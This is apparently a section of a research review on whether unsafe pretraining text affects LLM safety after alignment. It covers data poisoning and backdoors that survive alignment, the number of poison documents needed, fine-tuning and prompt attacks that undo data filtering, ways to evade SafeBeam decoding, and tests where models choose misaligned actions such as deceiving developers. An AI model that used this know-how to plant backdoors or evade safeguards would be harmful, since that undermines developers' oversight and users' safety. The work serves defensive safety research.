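Chang and colleagues made the largest comparison of corpora in their study of adversarial wordings. They used DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 corpora. For each corpus, they took three models with 1 billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens with a different random seed. They gave two copies of each of the 75 base models the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 aligned models to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, and compared the models' non-refusal rates prompt by prompt.

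| What two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Chance that a very weak point carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same corpus, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither corpus nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlations are corrected for the noise from drawing only 20 samples. A "very weak point" is a prompt that a model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten.

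Models trained on the same corpus were only slightly more alike than models trained on different ones. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with the same corpus, starting weights and order of examples. Small numerical differences in the computation still made the runs diverge, and the correlation between the aligned models was only 0.844. The corpus alone therefore does not determine which prompts will break a model.

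If heavily repeated text were easier to bring back, models trained on the same corpus should share more weak points than models trained on different corpora, but they share only slightly more. This is weaker evidence against the dose claim than it seems, because the most repeated texts on the web probably appear in most of the 25 corpora, so their effect could be part of what all the models have in common. The prompts also vary both the request and its wording, and nobody has checked how often answers to each request occur in the training data.

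The corpus matters more for how often a model breaks. It explained 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. The 49% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%.

The corpora differ in their sources, filtering and deduplication, and DataDecide did not design them to vary the amount of unsafe text. A corpus with more code or more forum discussions might produce a model that refuses less often for reasons unrelated to unsafe text. Because the corpora are public, researchers could measure how much unsafe text each contains and check whether that amount predicts the non-refusal rate.

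Any such study needs several models per corpus. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two corpora using one model from each reversed the order given by the full set of models 23.4% of the time. A single model's non-refusal rate estimated the rate for its corpus with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between corpora. The absolute rates are also unreliable, because the automated judge missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by the judge's labels and 27.8% after a check against human labels.

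### Adding abuse to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. They pretrained OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained two models at each percentage and scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts has unfinished passages that tend to provoke abuse.

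Before alignment, more toxic text made the models more toxic. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the average score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. After supervised fine-tuning or DPO, the models pretrained on 4chan scored lower than the clean one:

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuned, ToxiGen | Fine-tuned, Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
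|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The differences after supervised fine-tuning are small, but those after DPO are large. DPO barely changed the clean model, yet it cut the toxicity of the model with 10% 4chan text by more than two-thirds on Real Toxicity Prompts. The formula for the optimum predicts the reverse when rewards are equal, so DPO must have had a much stronger effect on the models trained on more abusive text.

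Li and colleagues suggest that these models learn a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A language model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its activations, so some concepts must partly share a direction. The entanglement of concept i is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1, so the overlap is 0 if two directions are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. If toxicity shared a direction with informal writing, for example, pushing the model away from one would also push it away from the other. Li and colleagues found that, in a tiny model with twelve patterns to represent in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

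They found a smaller effect of this kind in OLMo-1B. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan text than on the clean model. But the separation of concepts can't be the whole explanation, because the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose, while the benefit after alignment peaked at 10% to 15%. Perhaps a clearer representation helps at first, but the base model's greater tendency to be abusive eventually outweighs it.

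The benefit might also come from something other than toxicity. 4chan posts are informal exchanges, unlike most of the web pages in C4, so adding them may have prepared the models for the conversational examples used in alignment. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total, which may have helped. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion instead would test both explanations.

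These results contradict the claim that more unsafe text before alignment means more unsafe output after it. They provide much less evidence about reactivation, because Li and colleagues added different abusive text rather than more copies of the same text, and they did not retrain the aligned models to see how quickly toxicity returned. A clearer representation of toxicity might even make toxic output easier to restore for somebody who can edit the model, since Lee and colleagues brought it back by amplifying toxic neurons.

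The experiment closest to a test of reactivation used an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the model trained on 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, which pushes a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model.

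Li and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more robust, but the evidence is weak. They used only 200 requests, so chance could produce a gap of this size, even before allowing for differences between pretraining runs. Strong steering also damaged the second model more, raising its prediction error to 3.23, versus 2.88 for the clean model. Some attacks may therefore have failed because its output made less sense. They did not try the attack on the models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

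### Unsafe text with criticism attached

Unsafe text can also help a model keep its safety training if the text includes criticism of the unsafe content. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued training six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, each on 500 million tokens from a different source. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. One source was ordinary web text, and another combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions.

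After supervised fine-tuning, which taught all the models to refuse, the web model and the safety-text model refused at almost the same rate. DPO rewarded helpfulness and, as a side effect, lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web model and 24.0 in the safety-text model. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, with drops of 16.9 and 6.1 points.

The models probably did not just memorise refusals. Another source, discussions about values and how AI models should behave, had more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The effect of the safety text also remained when Lu and colleagues used it only once, rather than the 2.3 times needed to reach 500 million tokens.

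In a separate test, two models trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the model trained on the safety text last and 36 points in the model trained on it first. The order of the training text can therefore affect the results even when the contents are identical, and a count of unsafe documents would not capture this effect.

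It is unclear whether the unsafe drafts contributed to the protection or whether the critiques alone produced it. Training a model on only the drafts would test this. The protection was also less useful than it appears from the refusal rates, because the safety-text model refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were. Of the two factors of risk, the final stretch of pretraining changed refusal but did not clearly change the chance of harm.

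The timing of safety data in pretraining may matter less when a model is under attack. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that timing made no noticeable difference to the success of an automated attack under ordinary decoding. Starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining did make models more robust when the decoding method also guided them towards safe responses.

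### Which planted behaviours survive alignment?

In a poisoning experiment, researchers plant documents that teach a model a particular behaviour, usually in response to a piece of text called a trigger. Because they know which behaviour they planted, they can check whether it survives alignment training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. The planted text made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

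| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Survived, most clearly in larger models |
| Preferring a product or a false claim | No | Survived as a shift in probabilities |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

The last row is the most relevant to the hypothesis, because alignment training is meant to stop models from answering harmful requests. The planted examples made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens, yet the aligned models were not consistently less safe than unpoisoned ones.

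The difference may come from what the alignment data covered. The harmful requests in the planted documents came from a public dataset, and the safety training used preferred responses from the same dataset. The models had therefore been trained to respond safely to similar requests. Probably none of the alignment examples taught them not to write gibberish after a trigger, since ordinary users have no reason to include one in a prompt.

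Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. The trigger still often made the models' responses break down into nonsense. A more capable model might have retained the planted behaviour. The experiment also did not test whether further training could bring it back.

Behaviours that alignment does not target can survive it very well. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a fixed harmful command in the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They then trained the models as software agents, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. For each test prompt containing the backdoor's trigger, they sampled 32 responses and counted the attack as successful if any included the command.

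The largest model had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Because the model had 32 chances at each prompt, an average success rate of about 8% per response would be enough to reach the final figure. Models trained without the planted text never produced the command.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing a memorised unsafe span in an aligned model's output, because the command is a fixed string from the pretraining data. But it is not an example of reactivation. The base models rarely produced the command, apparently because they had not yet learned the test format, and it became common after supervised fine-tuning. None of the later stages taught the models to reject it, so there was no suppression to undo.

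The amount of planted text was also a poor guide to the success rate. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the corpus in every case, but the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest. Writing the planted documents in a different style reduced the largest model's rate to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would be as durable.

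### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Experiments with planted triggers suggest that adding clean text often fails to make a fixed amount of unsafe text harmless, so the share of unsafe text is not all that matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text, as developers usually do.

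The trigger worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The 100 documents that failed in the smallest model made up about 0.0014% of its tokens, almost nine times that share. The number of documents therefore predicts these results better than their share of the training tokens.

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also varied the amount of clean text from half to double the standard amount while keeping the model size fixed. The trigger still worked about equally well. Dilution could still have a weak effect. If the number of documents needed rose from 110 for the smallest corpus to 240 for the largest, 100 would fail and 250 would succeed at every corpus size.

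The study found the same pattern for unsafe behaviour taught during fine-tuning. In tests that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The study did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining survive safety training. In a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch languages, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

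These findings can be reconciled with Hubble, where the same number of copies left a weaker memory in a larger corpus, because the two experiments measured different things. Hubble tested recall of particular passages, while Souly and colleagues taught a general response through 250 different documents, each with its own random gibberish, so that only the trigger and the pattern repeated. Their results therefore show how many examples a model needs to learn a behaviour, not how many copies it needs to memorise a passage.

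Triggers may also be unusually resistant to dilution. An artificial trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model almost no examples of a normal response to it. For ordinary unsafe requests, by contrast, the web contains both instructions for making weapons and many pages that condemn them, so the balance between the two could affect what a model learns. This conjecture would explain why the number of documents matters more for triggers than for other behaviour.

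The safety-text experiment offers some support. Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens at later points in pretraining, and the protection against losing refusals fell from 9.1 percentage points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and later checkpoints may be harder to change for other reasons. Still, the same amount of text had almost no effect when added after 4 trillion tokens.

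The number of documents needed also depends on the behaviour. In the experiment with software agents, cutting the planted text from 0.1% of the corpus to 0.01% reduced the success rate for one type of trigger from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each of the lower percentages. Those 2,500 documents almost never produced the command, although a tenth as many reliably taught models to write gibberish. The corpus was always the same size, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents or their share caused the fall.

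Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of planted text mattered much less for gibberish. After alignment, models with 0.01% planted text behaved much like those with 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. Once a model has learned a simple behaviour thoroughly, more examples make little difference. Comparing two large amounts could therefore miss a strong effect of frequency at smaller ones.

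### A direct test of the hypothesis

No published experiment appears to test the hypothesis directly. Such an experiment would insert unsafe spans of several lengths into a corpus at controlled repetition counts, pretrain a model on it, train the model to refuse requests for the spans, and measure how easily it can be made to reproduce each one.

Existing work covers parts of this design. Hubble assigned repetition counts at random, but used harmless text and did not train the models to refuse. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* hid the planted secret by editing the weights rather than by teaching the model to refuse. The poisoning experiments varied the dose and included alignment training, but that training did not address most of the behaviours they planted.

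A direct test would need many models if all the spans in each model were repeated the same number of times, because results vary between pretraining runs. Given the variation that Chang and colleagues measured, each repetition count would need about eleven models for a difference of three percentage points to be twice its standard error. Giving different spans in the same model different counts would take fewer models, because the spans would share a pretraining run. But if heavily repeated unsafe text weakened the model's refusals in general, this design would miss the effect, because the rare spans would also become easier to extract and the comparison within the model would show no difference.

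## Does leaving unsafe text out of pretraining prevent reactivation?

Leaving dangerous technical text out of pretraining makes the knowledge much harder to bring out by fine-tuning than suppressing it afterwards does, as one would expect if suppression leaves the knowledge in the model. But a filtered model can still use the information when it appears in the prompt. Filtering has also worked poorly against abusive output and compliance with harmful requests, which depend less on particular facts.

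### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with text relevant to biological weapons and some without it. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms by having another model extract them from specialist papers. The strict filter drops every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removes 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus. A milder filter passes these documents to a small classifier and keeps those the classifier rates as harmless. Every version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

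O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original benchmark is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

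| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then mild for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer option was scored separately. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because some shortcuts remained in the questions. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, scoring only 11 points above guessing with the options separated. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had far more training, scored 21 points above. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring a modest amount of knowledge.

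### A control for the relearning test

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 specialist papers, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method alters a model's activations on dangerous text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. Before fine-tuning, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for far longer, and O'Brien and colleagues reported an advantage of more than a factor of ten over post-training safeguards.

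The filtered model serves as a control that most relearning tests lack, showing how much a model learns from the papers when it has almost no earlier knowledge to recover. The model with circuit breaking regained the knowledge much faster than the filtered model learned it, so it had probably kept a good deal of it.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gives even clearer evidence. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The articles evidently did not teach the answers, so the model with circuit breaking must already have contained them.

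The filtered models' resistance may depend on how little text the attack supplied. The strict filter had removed about 34.5 million documents from the main corpus, many of them harmless, while the attack trained the models on 24,453 documents, twice each. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data would be a serious obstacle for an attacker, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum includes writing the tests, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database.

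Attacks that changed only the prompt gave mixed results. Filtering held up better than circuit breaking against automatically optimised text, but worse when the prompt included 16 other questions with their answers. None of the models had ordinary refusal training, so the experiment does not show how filtering and refusals work together when a user rewords a request.

### Information supplied in the prompt

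To test whether a filtered model could use information it had never learned, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts from their training data without affecting their ability to read or willingness to answer. It lowers one of the two factors in the risk, the chance of unsafe content, but the reduction lasts only until somebody supplies that content.

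Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can look up a passage for the model can also read it themselves. That is a fair reply when the model is given a single abstract, but less so when it can read thousands of papers and work out how they fit together.

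### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, dealt with a much wider range of text, from profanity to incitement, in models with 1.7 billion weights. Two classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the higher score counted. They then put the unsafe documents to use in several ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive.
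- Documents scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles that draw a moral lesson from the refusal.
- A program inserted a special warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, about one for every 20 tokens.

Maini and colleagues checked the rewriting by counting how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occurred per million tokens. The phrases were much rarer in the rewritten text than in the original, but some remained because the lessons still discuss the same subjects. The count is a crude measure of danger. The list includes "suicide hotline" and "home address", which mostly occur in harmless text, and dangerous instructions could contain none of the listed phrases.

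The attack results are more informative. Before any alignment training, a standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts with harmful text, compared with 11% for a model pretrained with the safety measures. Safety fine-tuning then reduced the rates for all the models to similar, low levels. When Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths problems, the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. The table shows the rates after maths training as they added safety measures to pretraining one at a time.

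| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone did not help. Maini and colleagues conclude that it increases risk, but a gap of five points between two models could easily be chance, since the variation Chang and colleagues measured between pretraining runs implies a standard error of about that size. Still, filtering clearly did not have the large benefit it had for biology. The improvement came from adding text, and the most successful version kept unsafe text in the corpus with warning tags attached. This fits the finding that 4chan posts in pretraining made later detoxification more effective.

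O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of these models. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the standard one. It was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. This is plausible, since a model can build an insult from ordinary words. But the biology experiment also used larger models, a different filter and a different kind of test, any of which could have contributed to the difference in results. Applying both filters to the same model would be a fairer comparison.

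### When to start, and how to decode

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes a follow-up that used the same rewritten text, refusals and tags, but varied when they entered pretraining. The models saw only safe documents for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the base models that got the added material from 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe documents was the least safe. After maths training, starting at 20% worked best.

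The warning tags also make possible a decoding method called SafeBeam, which extends several partial responses at once and, at each step, discards the half with the highest predicted probability of a warning tag coming next. A model that has learned the tags well should give them a probability of about 5% in unsafe text and almost zero elsewhere, so this probability can be used to detect unsafe text.

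Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the automated attack mentioned earlier better than those that started at 0% or saw only safe documents, but only when decoding with SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose another decoding method.

SafeBeam always filters out half of the candidates, so if all of them are harmful, half still remain. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could also search for text that makes the model comply and makes the warning tag less likely.

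Starting earlier also gives a model more rewritten text and more refusals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. The researchers reply that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. This is reasonable, but random differences between pretraining runs could also explain that inconsistency.

### Missing knowledge or a changed disposition?

*Alignment Pretraining* helps to separate what a model knows from how it tends to behave, because some of its experiments changed a model's disposition without removing any training text. It tested how text about AI affects a model's choices, using 4,174 questions that each offer an AI system one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers. For one model, a blocklist removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus. Two others were trained on the full corpus plus about 1%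 synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in similar situations.

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of the two groups of questions.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
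| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% are weak evidence of a bad disposition. The scores of 9% and 6% are much stronger evidence of a good one. The model with those scores had trained on the same natural text about misbehaving AI as the model with the full corpus, so ignorance cannot explain its choices. The models trained with the biology filter, by contrast, lacked the knowledge but would readily use it once they had it.

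Removing text about AI also reduced misaligned choices, though by less than adding good examples did. Filtering can therefore affect a propensity, at least in this kind of test, so O'Brien's distinction between knowledge and propensities cannot be absolute.

Much of the effect remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the full corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. This 25-point gap was about 70% of the 36-point gap measured before this training, although the two tests used different prompts. The safety examples in the later training dealt mainly with misuse by users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI, so training aimed at the tested behaviour might have narrowed the gap further.

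The model trained on text about bad behaviour ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the full corpus, so more bad examples did not lead to worse alignment. The amount of good text did not determine the result either. Adding 500 million tokens of it in the last 1% of base training led to a misaligned action rate of 15.2% after alignment training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as much was spread over all of pretraining.

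These results come from fairly small models choosing between two written options, so they do not show how a model would act during a long task with real tools.

### What the filters miss

A filter that looks for particular terms can miss a paraphrase in plain language. O'Brien's blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in its tests, but the tests were too easy. The test documents were specialist papers like those that supplied the terms, machine-written variations on such papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Flagged pages can't be used to measure what the blocklist misses, so its success rate on the web as a whole could be much lower.

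Maini and colleagues checked their two classifiers against scores from GPT-4o-mini. Together, the classifiers flagged 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini rated as unsafe to any degree. They gave a score of 3 or more to only 75% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini scored that high. A simple profanity checker flagged just 3% of the unsafe documents.

Even a filter that misses a small share of unsafe documents can leave many in a large corpus. If a tenth of the 34.5 million documents removed by the strict biology filter were truly relevant, and the filter caught 98% of all such documents, it would have left about 70,000 behind, nearly three times as many as the fine-tuning attack used. Deduplication would not remove them if each was worded differently.

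The 6.9-billion-parameter models apparently learned little from the documents the filter missed. Larger models may learn more, because they can pick up rarer facts and usually train on bigger corpora, where the same filter would miss more documents.

### What the filters cost

A broad filter also removes useful text. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and in the test that included web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but these benchmarks mostly measure reading, common sense and broad knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also checked for lost biology knowledge using school and college questions. They left out virology, where a loss of legitimate knowledge is most likely, because it overlapped with the subject they were trying to remove.

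The classifier is a partial solution. Using it throughout training gave almost the same results on the weapons-related questions as the strict filter and a slightly higher average on the general benchmarks.

The evidence conflicts on whether the broader filters make models lose knowledge. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the model trained only on safe documents answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, against 12.7% for the model given rewritten text from the start. In Maini's experiments, the model trained only on safe documents did slightly better than the one given rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, at 34.6% against 33.3%. These results do not establish that rewriting unsafe documents preserves facts that filtering would lose, though it may.

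### Could general skill rebuild the missing knowledge?

A sufficiently capable model might deduce the filtered material from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien's models had too little training to settle this, and the benchmark mostly tests specific facts, which are hard to deduce. General reasoning alone won't reveal, for example, which mutations a particular experiment found. Filtering may protect less well against requests for help with planning or troubleshooting, where a model can draw on general laboratory knowledge.

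Benchmark scores can also rise without the model recovering the missing facts. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false information and added them to the training data. They expected this to make the filtered models even less knowledgeable, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that familiarity with the subject's vocabulary helped the models guess. To learn whether general skill can replace filtered knowledge, researchers would need to filter the training data of much more capable models and test them on problems that require several steps of reasoning. They would also need a way to tell correct solutions from lucky guesses.
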